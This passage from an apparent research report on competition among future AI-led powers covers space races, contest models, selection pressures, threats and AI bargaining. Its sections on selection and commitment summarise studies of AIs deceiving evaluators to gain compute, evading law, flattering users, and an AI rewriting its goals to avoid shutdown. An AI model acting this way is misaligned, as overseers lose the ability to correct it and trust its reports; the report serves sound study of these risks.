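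The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the race would end long before that delay became decisive. Over an infinite distance, even that delay would eventually let the faster colonists surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Digital copies can also check one another for errors, which makes accidental changes in values much rarer than mutations in living things.

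This argument requires settlers who can hold back for billions of years and protect their goals from both deliberate and accidental changes. Somebody also has to give the probes those goals. If the fastest probes contained minds that suffered, settlers might have to choose between using such probes too and falling behind. Even if everything went well and nothing was wasted, an equal split with pure expanders would give the expanders half of the reachable universe.

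### How much the race would burn

Hanson's papers don't estimate what share of all resources the colonists would use up, and a simple model shows how large it could be. Suppose two groups each own half of a galaxy worth 100, and compete for a second galaxy that is also worth 100. Each group's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends up with

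50 − *a* + 100*a*/(*a* + *b*).

In equilibrium, each rival spends 25. They split the second galaxy equally and end up with 75 each, a quarter less than the 100 each they would have had if they had agreed to split it without a race.

The result depends on the assumption that spending more always wins a larger share. But the table of speeds suggests that extra energy soon saves very little time. Sandberg calculated that the mass of one solar system could send about 50 billion billion kilograms of probes to each of ten billion stars at 96% of the speed of light. Even for an extremely high speed, at which γ is 100 million, a group would have to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide as for γ = 2. The resources needed for speed are therefore tiny compared with everything the probes could reach.

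Stars also release their energy slowly. If a race across the galaxy lasted 100,000 years and used all the light of a star like the Sun, it would consume about one part in 100,000 of the light the star emits in its lifetime. A race could burn much more if colonists could turn a star's mass into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes. They might also spend resources on more probes or on warships, whose benefits have no limit comparable to the speed of light.

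The argument that a race for speed would use up most of the universe is therefore weak, but other forms of competition could still be very wasteful. Sandberg himself warned that groups could cause major waste if they lost contact before agreeing on good rules, because no one could enforce new ones across the distances between them.

### Dividing space before the race

Existing space law leaves most of these questions open. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but doesn't make clear what companies may take. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes the American position on private extraction as very permissive. A 2015 American law lets companies own the space resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles promoted by the United States, also accept mining.

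China and Russia have declined to sign the accords. According to The Space Review, they are developing their own framework around a planned lunar research station. The article argues that these rivals would never accept shared rules that respected freedom and innovation, so it recommends that the United States fill the gaps in the treaties with non-binding principles and domestic laws. Such rules could guide American companies and their partners but would do little to stop a race between the two blocs.

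The use of space resources is moving ahead of the law. Spacecraft have brought back material from asteroids, and their operators treated it as their own with little objection. At least two companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects solar energy while orbiting the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that every step in building a Dyson swarm has a legal precedent, even though no government ever decided that one company could take the Sun's output.

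Forethought proposed delaying large claims until people have had time to decide how to share space. Countries could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. To avoid restricting today's small projects, the rules could take effect only after an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of Earth's. Leaving the rest of the Solar System alone would also slow industrial growth as industry reached the limits of Earth's sunlight, keeping it about a billion times smaller than it could otherwise become.

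A separate clause in new laws and treaties could make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for missions that inspectors had confirmed were scientific. Forethought suggested that negotiators might accept such a clause without much resistance, because few of them expect it to matter soon. A minor phrase in a treaty could come to cover a great deal. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", and those other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon.

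A rule against seizing resources in space wouldn't physically stop a country that had already outgrown everyone else. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a seizure clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to act while they still could. They would have the best chance while rockets still had to leave from launch sites on Earth. Countries might also find it easiest to agree before anyone knows who will lead, because a clear leader would be giving up resources it expected to win.

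## How much value could a race destroy, and how?

If rivals race instead of agreeing how to share space, the amount of value lost depends on what goes wrong. A war might set everyone back by a few years, while AI with the wrong goals could take everything permanently. The table lists six ways a race could destroy value, and one can lead to another.

| Route | How much it could cost | How long the loss would last |
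|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nearly everything | Permanent, unless people regain control |
| War damage | Most of the economy, or everything if nobody survives | Years for industry, for ever for the dead |
| Spending on competition | Half of the prize with two rivals, more with many | Until the contest ends, or for ever if rivals must stay armed |
| Selection for growth or power | Nearly everything | Probably permanent |
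| Threats that someone carries out | More than everything, since the result can be worse than nothing | As long as the harm continues |
| Trades that rivals never make | Almost half in the example below | Permanent once rivals lose contact |

### Accidents and wars

The value a race destroys depends on how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the chance is 75% when three labs race and 6% when they follow a common rule. If a catastrophe destroys everything, racing destroys, on average, 69% of the value of a safe outcome. If the chance were 70% even without a race, racing would destroy only 5%. People who think superintelligence is almost certain to escape control, with or without a race, therefore have less reason to blame the race and more reason to object to building superintelligence at all.

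A war might do little lasting damage to industry. If it destroyed nine-tenths of all factories, and robots could double what was left every year, industry would recover in a little over three years. Even a thousand-year setback would waste only about one five-millionth of the Sun's remaining light. But measuring the damage this way means treating the people who died as replaceable, which few would accept. A war could also cause a permanent loss by killing everyone or by leaving a worse winner in control of the future.

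### What rivals spend on competing

In a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In that model, two rivals racing for a second galaxy each spend a quarter of the prize.

Suppose the prize is worth *V*, A spends *a*, and all the other rivals together spend *Y*. A can expect

*Va*/(*a* + *Y*) − *a*.

Spending one more unit raises A's expected winnings by about *VY*/(*a* + *Y*)². A keeps spending until this gain falls to 1, which is what the extra unit costs. If all *n* rivals are alike and each spends *x*, then *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, so

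*V*(*n* − 1)*x*/(*nx*)² = 1, which gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Together they spend *n* times as much, or *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 11 | 8% | 91% | 0.8% |

Each rival spends less as the field grows, but the total rises towards the full value of the prize.

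The waste also depends on how much extra spending improves the odds. In a common extension of the model, each rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power *r*, and two equal rivals spend *rV*/4 each on a prize worth *V*. Together they waste 5% of the prize if *r* is 0.1 and all of it if *r* is 2. A race to distant stars probably has a low *r*, because extra energy soon saves very little time. A war in which the slightly larger force wins everything is closer to the case where *r* is 2.

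Two rivals waste less in total when one values the prize less than the other does. If A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 25, A spends 16 and B spends 4, for a total of 20. If both valued it at 100, they would spend a total of 50.

The model's assumption that rivals have enough to spend this much would be false if the prize were most of the universe. Two powers that own 1 unit each can't spend 250 each on a prize worth 1,000. Together they would spend the 2 units they have, or 0.2% of the prize. This might be ruinous for people alive at the time, but it would barely reduce what the winner could later do.

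A permanent rivalry would destroy more value. If two powers divided everything between them and each spent a tenth of its income on weapons to deter the other forever, a tenth of all future resources would go to the arms race. Some of that spending could have useful by-products, such as better computers, so these figures are closer to upper limits.

### Selection for growth and power

Competition can also destroy value by changing what kinds of minds survive. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run as software, copy themselves and compete for work. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, until no conscious mind remains. In another, the minds stay conscious but give up play, humour, love and art, because those things don't help them multiply.

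Minds that still enjoy themselves could become a tiny share of the population without being attacked, if they grow more slowly than the rest. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one grows by 10% in each round while the other spends some of its resources on pleasure and grows by 9%. After 500 rounds, the second population is about 1% of the total. Bostrom allowed that some displays might survive as proof of quality, as a peacock's tail does, but minds that could check one another's abilities directly would need them less.

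In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The best precedent may be the spread of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually outnumbered hunter-gatherers and won when the two fought over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but people who disliked farming could only move away, take it up or die.

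Competition looks weaker than this today. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for example, though Assadi thought they would be more competitive if they didn't. He suspected that this freedom to make uncompetitive choices might be temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, but population growth could end that if wealth reached a limit. Technology also changes too fast for the most competitive set of institutions to emerge and displace the rest. If technology stopped changing, there would be enough time for that to happen.

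Assadi identified three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that were profitable but unwanted, strong cooperation between states could do the same, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence),

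where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. Getting below 1% requires almost 80% confidence in each. Assadi noted that the result should be lower if extinction or an AI takeover might come first.

But an evolutionary future could still be good. Competition also produced much of what people value today, and Assadi left open how good or bad such a future would be. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the chance that people won't choose their future, not for the chance that they will lose most of its value.

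Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument directly to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions natural selection needs: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful.

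Hendrycks expected the winners to be selfish, in the sense that they would spread at people's expense, whether or not they intended to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus illegal ones it expects to get away with, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks thought that an AI generation might eventually take minutes, which would give selection far more chances to act on AIs than it has had on people.

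*Selfish* has a very broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless. A tractor could also meet that standard, which is far weaker than valuing nothing except one's own growth.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but thought it was more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they often choose docile ones. Companies likewise choose which AI systems to copy, and their customers may want obedience. Engineers also copy good ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

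*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. Customers do reward these traits, but this also shows how selection can go wrong. A flattering AI pleases its users without helping them, and people may have trouble telling whether they are being helped or only flattered.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each line of descendants gets. If an AI can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving its evaluators, selection in the model produces systems that do both. For example, suppose two designs start with equal computing power. One scores 8 for ability, while the other scores 7 for ability and 3 more for misleading its evaluators. If each generation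 multiplies a design's computing power in proportion to its total score, the deceptive design gains 25% on the honest one every generation and has about nine times as much computing power after ten generations.

Harris suggested allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. He also found that success need not increase over the generations, because a successful AI might design poor successors. Success does rise to the highest level the AI systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Even then, the results for people could be catastrophic if an AI's success is an imperfect guide to its value to them and the harm it can do is unlimited.

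Some AI systems might do better by helping people who can help them in return. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), helping people slows an AI's immediate reproduction but can strengthen the society that supports it. Selection can therefore favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour. But if AI systems can't target their help accurately enough, selection favours giving no help.

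The comparison with dog breeding holds only while people decide which AI systems run. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry called natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things. A race could lead to unsupervised reproduction if rivals gave their AI systems control of factories and computing power because human approval was too slow.

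The size of the loss depends mainly on whether agents with better values can keep up. Patient settlers in space might do so by putting off things they enjoy, and Assadi added that if an AI's goals drifted, people might restore an earlier version of it. But even if no agent's values drift, competition can increase the share held by any agents that cared only about growth from the start.

### Threats that someone carries out

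A rivalry could also make the future worse than an empty universe. Suppose A demands 20 units of resources from B and threatens to do something that B would consider as bad as losing 200. Carrying out the threat would cost A 5. If B gives in with probability *q*, and A always acts when B refuses, A can expect

20*q* − 5(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *q* is above 20%. If *q* is 30%, A gains 2.5 on average, even though it has to carry out 70% of its threats. B loses 146 on average. A can therefore do enormous harm for a very small gain.

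B would be safe if A knew that B never gave in to threats, because threatening B would only cost A money. The greatest harm comes when A wrongly expects B to give in, and has committed itself to carrying out the threat or wants to protect its reputation.

An agent that cares about others' suffering can be extorted in more ways. If B cares about suffering anywhere, A could threaten to create vast numbers of digital minds and make them suffer, even if A has no other use for them. Dawn Drescher, in a comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), considered outcomes with extreme suffering much more likely with several powers than with one, and much worse than losing 90% of the future's value. She thought such an outcome might happen but didn't predict that it would.

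Even a small chance of carried-out threats could destroy more expected value than every other route. If the best future is worth 100 and one full of carried-out threats is worth −1,000, a 2% chance of getting the second instead of the first lowers the expected value by 22. If the bad future is worth −10,000, the same 2% chance lowers it by 202, more than twice the value of the best future. There is little evidence for any particular probability, and people disagree widely about how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering, so an estimate of the total loss that includes this route could be almost any size.

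### Trades that rivals never make

Peaceful rivals can still waste a lot by failing to trade. Suppose there are 100 units of resources near Earth and 100 in distant galaxies. Agent A mainly wants to look after the region around Earth, so it values a nearby unit at 1 and a distant one at 0.1. Agent B has the opposite preferences. If each takes half of both, each gets a value of 50 + 5 = 55. If they trade so that A has everything nearby and B has everything distant, each gets 100. Without the trade, they each lose 45% of the value they could have had.

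Trades about how to use resources could be even more valuable. Suppose A wants to fill its galaxies with happy minds, while B cares most about preventing suffering. A might be able to use 1% of its resources to guarantee that none of its minds suffered, and B would gladly give A more than that in return. But B would need to check that A was keeping its promise, and they might be millions of light-years apart.

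A decisive victory also destroys these gains. The winner has nobody left to trade with, so if it doesn't share the loser's values, it has no reason to give up even 1% of its resources for something the loser would have valued enormously.

### When losing most of the resources is a small loss

How much these losses matter depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources. Suppose the future could offer 10²⁰ times the energy people use today, roughly the output of five million suns. If twice as much energy always does twice as much good, losing nine-tenths of the energy loses nine-tenths of the value. But if each tenfold increase in energy does the same amount of good, there are 20 such increases between the present and the best future. Losing nine-tenths of the energy then undoes only one of them, or 5% of the gain.

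| What happens | Loss if value grows in step with resources | Loss if each tenfold increase adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals waste half of everything | 50% | 1.5% |
| Agents with worthless goals take 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Agents with worthless goals take 99.9% | 99.9% | 15% |
| There is a 10% chance of gaining nothing | 10% on average | 10% on average |

In the middle column, a certain loss of 90% of the resources is nine times as bad as a 10% chance of losing everything, but in the right-hand column it is only half as bad. People who think value levels off should therefore worry most about extinction, loss of control and threats being carried out, and much less about waste.

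The idea that value levels off as resources grow is more plausible for one person's comfort than for the number of lives. A second fortune changes a person's life less than the first. But if every additional planet could support another billion good lives, and each life mattered as much as the last, value would grow in proportion to resources.

Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, argued that prosperity makes fighting less attractive overall because, although there is more to steal, people who already have plenty value each extra dollar less. Assadi cautioned that this depends on present human psychology, which could change. Selection might help change it, because agents that are satisfied with a little stop competing and leave the rest to agents that always want more.

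But rivals of these two kinds could also make an unusually good deal. If A's value levels off as in the right-hand column, 1% of all resources gives A 90% of its maximum gain. B, whose value grows in proportion to its resources, could take the other 99%. Each would get at least 90% of what it wanted, whereas a war could leave either with nothing.

### Would a single winner be better?

Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably stop evolution from taking a bad course. He used the word broadly, so a democratic world government, a dominant AI or even a set of norms that everyone had to obey would count. A singleton could support agents whose lives contained more than work and tax those that did nothing but grow. It would have to act before the growers became too strong to control.

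A singleton would also end wars, contests for territory and threats between great powers. It wouldn't need to hurry, so it could spend thousands of years deciding what to do with the galaxies. These benefits are large, but people would get them only if the singleton had good aims and kept them.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be much more stable than any earlier totalitarian state. Its rulers would have no free country to compare themselves with. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, so they could more easily follow a rule of "Avoid all change".

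AI could make such a state last even longer. Assadi described how a civilisation might protect its values with AI systems that enforce laws, never age and can return to an earlier version if their goals drift. These methods would work equally well for a tyrant, and life extension could also keep the same leaders in power indefinitely.

Decent rulers could do lasting harm too. Most people in 1700 accepted practices that almost everyone now condemns, and a permanent government set up then might have preserved slavery forever. Hanson raised a different danger, that a world government could decay with nothing to replace it. Organisms, firms, software and legal systems all seem to decay with age, and competition replaces the ones that do, but a world government would have no competitors.

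A world with several powers would give people more chances to learn from mistakes than a singleton, which might allow only one attempt. If the first superintelligence had subtly wrong goals, developers could study its failures and do better with the second. Researchers in 2015 would have struggled to make today's language models behave well without having seen one. The methods that now work reasonably well came from years of trial and error on weaker models.

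Weaker powers could also unite against the strongest. A leader that could defeat any one of its rivals might still lose to three of them together, so none could safely try to rule the rest. Coming second in the development race would then be less frightening, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners. One badly behaved AI need not be a catastrophe if the others could contain it, much as most societies survive some violent criminals.

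Defences that stop a dangerous AI from taking over also stop a benevolent one from removing its dangerous rivals. If attack is much easier than defence, a single rogue AI could do immense damage before the others could respond.

A comparison shows how much depends on whether value levels off. Suppose any AI-led power has a 50% chance of having good aims. A singleton then has a 50% chance of achieving everything and otherwise achieves nothing, so it is worth 50 out of 100 on average. Suppose instead that five powers share the resources equally, waste 20% of them on competition and otherwise leave each other alone.

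| | One winner | Five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in step with resources | 50 | 40 |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 50 | 95 |

In the first row, dividing the resources brings no benefit on average, so the waste makes five powers worse than one. In the second row, a fifth of the resources is almost as good as all of them, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five powers has good aims. Even if the five powers wasted 80% of the resources, as equal rivals do in a Tullock contest, the outcome would still be worth 92.

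But the powers' aims might not be independent. If their developers all used the same flawed training method, there could be a 50% chance that all five had bad aims, which would remove most of the advantage. The comparison also leaves out threats and wars. A cruel power with a fifth of the universe and four rivals to threaten could do more harm than a singleton that was merely indifferent to people.

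### Would several powers lose 90% of the value?

In the poll on which Drescher commented, Brazilek and colleagues asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed that multipolar worlds would "compete away >90% of net value". They wanted to find out where people disagreed, and the 90% figure is not a calculated estimate.

Paolo Bova, who had worked on race models, made the most detailed argument for this view. He wrote that most of these models suggest competition destroys most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases. He thought competing AI systems might do even worse by neglecting things people care about, although they might also find better ways to coordinate.

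Race models show only how competition could make developers careless before anyone has built superintelligence, and the careless winner could just as easily become a singleton. They provide little evidence about how several powers would treat each other afterwards. Bova himself noted that concentrated power could also destroy most of the future's value.

Ozzie Gooen was more hopeful because he thought that rivals that were even "halfway-reasonable" could have AI systems negotiate for them. He still expected people to settle for a future with perhaps 90% less value than the one he would choose, but he blamed this on their values, which a single world government might share.

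Waste alone is unlikely to destroy more than 90% of the value. In a Tullock contest, that would take more than ten equal rivals who can all spend as much as they like. Selection could destroy that much if agents that cared only about growth took more than 90% of the resources, but this would require patient agents with better values to fall far behind, and value to keep growing in proportion to resources. Carried-out threats could destroy more than 90% even if they were rare, but only on views that give enough weight to extreme suffering.

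The claim also depends on what would happen without competition. If using everything well is worth 100, a single winner with a 20% chance of doing so, who otherwise achieved nothing, would achieve 20 on average. Several competing powers would lose more than 90% of that value only if they achieved less than 2.

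## Could advanced AI systems strike bargains and keep them?

Rivals that want different things can gain much more from trade than from war. Suppose again that two agents, A and B, together have 100 units of resources near Earth and 100 in distant galaxies. This time, A values a nearby unit at 1 and a distant one at 0.2, and B has the opposite preferences.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
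| An even war that destroys a fifth of everything | 48 on average | 48 on average |
| Each takes half of both kinds | 60 | 60 |
| A takes everything nearby and B everything distant | 100 | 100 |

The winner of the war gets 80 units of each kind, worth 96, so even a side that was certain to win would prefer the trade. If war destroyed only a tenth of the resources, victory would be worth 108, and a side certain to win would want more than the 100 it gets from the trade. B could still avoid war by giving up slightly more than 40 of the distant units, which would leave it with almost 60.

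Secrets and broken promises can prevent such deals, and no court could enforce a contract between powers that strong. AI systems might have substitutes for courts, because a rival can copy, inspect and test software in ways that are impossible with a human leader.

### What they could trade

People with different moral views can make an exchange that each side thinks improves the world. Ord named this kind of exchange "moral trade" in a paper of the same title. For example, one person might agree to recycle if another stops dropping litter.

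MacAskill and Moorhouse considered much larger moral trades in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also trade because they disagree about how soon to use resources, or how much to risk on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

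Some uses of resources could serve two goals at once. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose these minds give each group 80% of the value it would get from spending the same resources on its own goal alone. If the groups pool 100 units of resources, each gets a value of 80, compared with 50 if they split the resources evenly and pursue their goals separately.

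Groups with similar values may find less to trade. If two groups care only about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship can satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubted that trade would help much between groups that always want more resources and have very particular ideas about how to use them. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

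### Merging two goals

A and B could also build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, and hand it their power. If it gives both goals equal weight, a nearby unit is worth 0.5 if used for A's goal and 0.1 if used for B's. The successor would therefore use everything nearby for A and, by the same reasoning, everything distant for B.

The successor does the same for any weight on A's goal between one-sixth and five-sixths, so A and B don't need to agree on an exact figure. Above five-sixths, it uses everything for A. A weighted mix therefore can't reliably produce an outcome in between, such as 108 for A and 60 for B. To get that, they would have to have the successor follow fixed shares.

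A merger removes the temptation to break the deal later, because neither side keeps the power to do so. But it also makes mistakes very damaging, so each side must be sure that the successor has the goals they agreed on and that its rival hasn't kept back weapons.

### Programs that read each other

It is hard to trust a promise from someone who could later change their mind. A program follows its instructions, so another program could read those instructions before deciding what to do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program to choose on its behalf, and both submit this one:

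*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

As in the report's first example of that game, each player gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. The two identical programs hold back, so each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, its rival's program races, and the player that switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so joint restraint is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

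Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. The theorem shows that a deal could hold, but it doesn't help the players choose one.

Under the early designs, two programs that differed by a single character would race each other, even if both were built to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these designs brittle for this reason. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that could cooperate without being identical. One of them, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will hold back. If it finds one, it holds back too. Otherwise, it races.

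When two DupocBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. It concerns statements that would have to be true if they had a proof. If a system can prove that a statement is of this kind, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs hold back. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and hold back, making the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that the proof exists, as long as the programs can search far enough.

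Intuition is a poor guide to how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues found some that cooperate with each other even though people would expect them to race. They left open what DupocBot would do against CupodBot, which holds back unless it can prove that the other program will race. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled that question with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

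Real rivals could rarely read each other completely. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and proving what those weights will do in a new situation is very hard. A rival would also need to know that the system it had inspected was the one in use. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that making agents reveal their code may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

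How reliable inspections must be depends on what cheating would bring. In the example above, suppose a program that plans to race has a chance *m* of passing as one that will hold back. Cheating is then worth

4*m* + 1(1 − *m*) = 1 + 3*m*,

which is less than 3 if *m* is below two-thirds. Inspections that catch just over a third of cheats are enough. But if racing alone brought a decisive strategic advantage worth 30, they would have to catch more than 93%.

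Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs playing a prisoner's dilemma could learn about each other. More transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also produced more cooperation in simulations where successful programs became more common over time.

### Revealing a secret without being exploited

A country could sometimes avoid a war by proving its strength, but the proof might also reveal its weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a country with a strong army and a hidden weak point. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover the weak point.

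Suppose the country and its rival dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. The country has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. The rival thinks there is an 80% chance that the army is weak, so it offers only 20. A weak country would accept, but a strong one expects 60 from war and fights.

If the country lets inspectors in, the rival will raise its offer to 60, the least a strong country would accept. But if the rival then attacks the weak point and does 15 worth of damage, the country is left with 45. It therefore refuses the inspection and goes to war.

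In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, the country uses a program that first reads the rival's program, and discloses the strength of the army only if the rival has committed to leave the weak point alone and offer good terms. If they agree on 70 for the country and 30 for the rival, each gets 10 more than it would expect from war.

AI developers could face the same problem. A company that let a rival test its best model would prove how capable the model was, but might also help the rival copy or attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that AI systems in 2023 couldn't make such conditional disclosures, and presented their result as an upper limit on how well future systems could cooperate.

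### Making a fight less costly

Rivals may be unable to agree on a deal because each expects the other to back down. In the game of Chicken, two players drive towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, gave this example, with scores for A and then B:

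| What they choose | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new version, A and B write down their choices and commit in advance to what will follow from them. B also has an extra option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this on its own. But if A has written "dare" and B "swerve", B concedes and A transfers 3 to B, so they get 5 and 3. If both have written "dare", they actually crash with a probability of five-twelfths and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

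Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change. In both versions, a player should dare if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is less than one in six. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, both can accept the change without agreeing on who would have backed down.

The players clash as often as before, but each clash does less damage. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that such improvements exist in almost every game if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to the result. The main exceptions are games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The method only works for rivals that can make binding commitments.

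### Changing goals to be believed

An AI system could make a promise credible by changing what it wants. Suppose a rival's help is worth 10 to the system, which promises to pay 3 afterwards. Once the rival has helped, the system would gain 3 by not paying. The rival foresees this and refuses, so the system gets nothing. But if the system first changes its goals so that it counts breaking a promise as a loss of 5, it will pay. The rival can then safely help, and the system ends up with 7 by its original standards.

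*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions for an AI to change its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goals. The paper opens with an AI that wants only to make paperclips and fears that its programmers will turn it off. It rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it will make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down.

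A system that can rewrite its goals once may be able to do so again. In the story, the AI worries that its earlier self secretly installed a way to restore the old goals and then faked its memories. It spends a lot of computing power searching itself for such a mechanism, and a rival would have even more reason to worry that one exists.

A system's motive to change its goals also depends on the balance of power. Miller and colleagues expected a system to keep its original goals if it was far stronger than everyone else, and to change them somewhat if it faced a few powerful rivals. If many equal rivals were competing at the edge of survival, each would give up almost all its original goals to become better at winning trust and avoiding attack. The rivals might then keep their agreements.

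### Why a deal might still fail

Even systems that can keep promises may disagree about what is fair. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning the war over the nearby and distant resources. A can then expect 72 from war and B 24. B proposes the simple trade, because it gives each of them 100. A replies that they should gain equally compared with war, so A should get 108 and B 60. Either proposal is far better for both than fighting, but they will still fight if each has irrevocably committed itself to its own idea of fairness.

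Committing first can also be an advantage, because a rival that learns of the commitment in time may do better to give in than to fight. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about the other, which makes clashing demands more likely. Under *Boomerang*, a proposal posted on an online forum, no commitment would become binding until a set period had passed. Each participant could then confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. This would help only if the parties adopted the rule before any of them had committed in secret.

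The methods that make an AI system's promises credible can also make its threats credible. A system could change its goals so that it wanted revenge even if taking it did the system great harm, or so that it would never give in to blackmail. If a system that had made the first change threatened a rival that had made the second, the rival would not give in and the system would carry out its threat.

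Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that people with the best moral views might be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse weren't sure that rivals could agree on a stable legal system to prevent this extortion.

### How current models behave

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes situations, such as a defence minister's choice between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into two-player games. In the main test, each model played both sides, with no communication between them. The table shows how often the models made the choice that was best for the two sides together.

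| Type of game | Situations | Best joint choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Trust dilemma | 317 | 57% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Both must choose the same option but have different favourites | 141 | 47% |
| Both must choose the same option and have no favourite | 180 | 80% |

The overall figure was 61%, including 28 easy games with no conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 made the cooperative choice in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%. More capable models weren't consistently more cooperative. When the models saw only the payoffs, without the story, they raced in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

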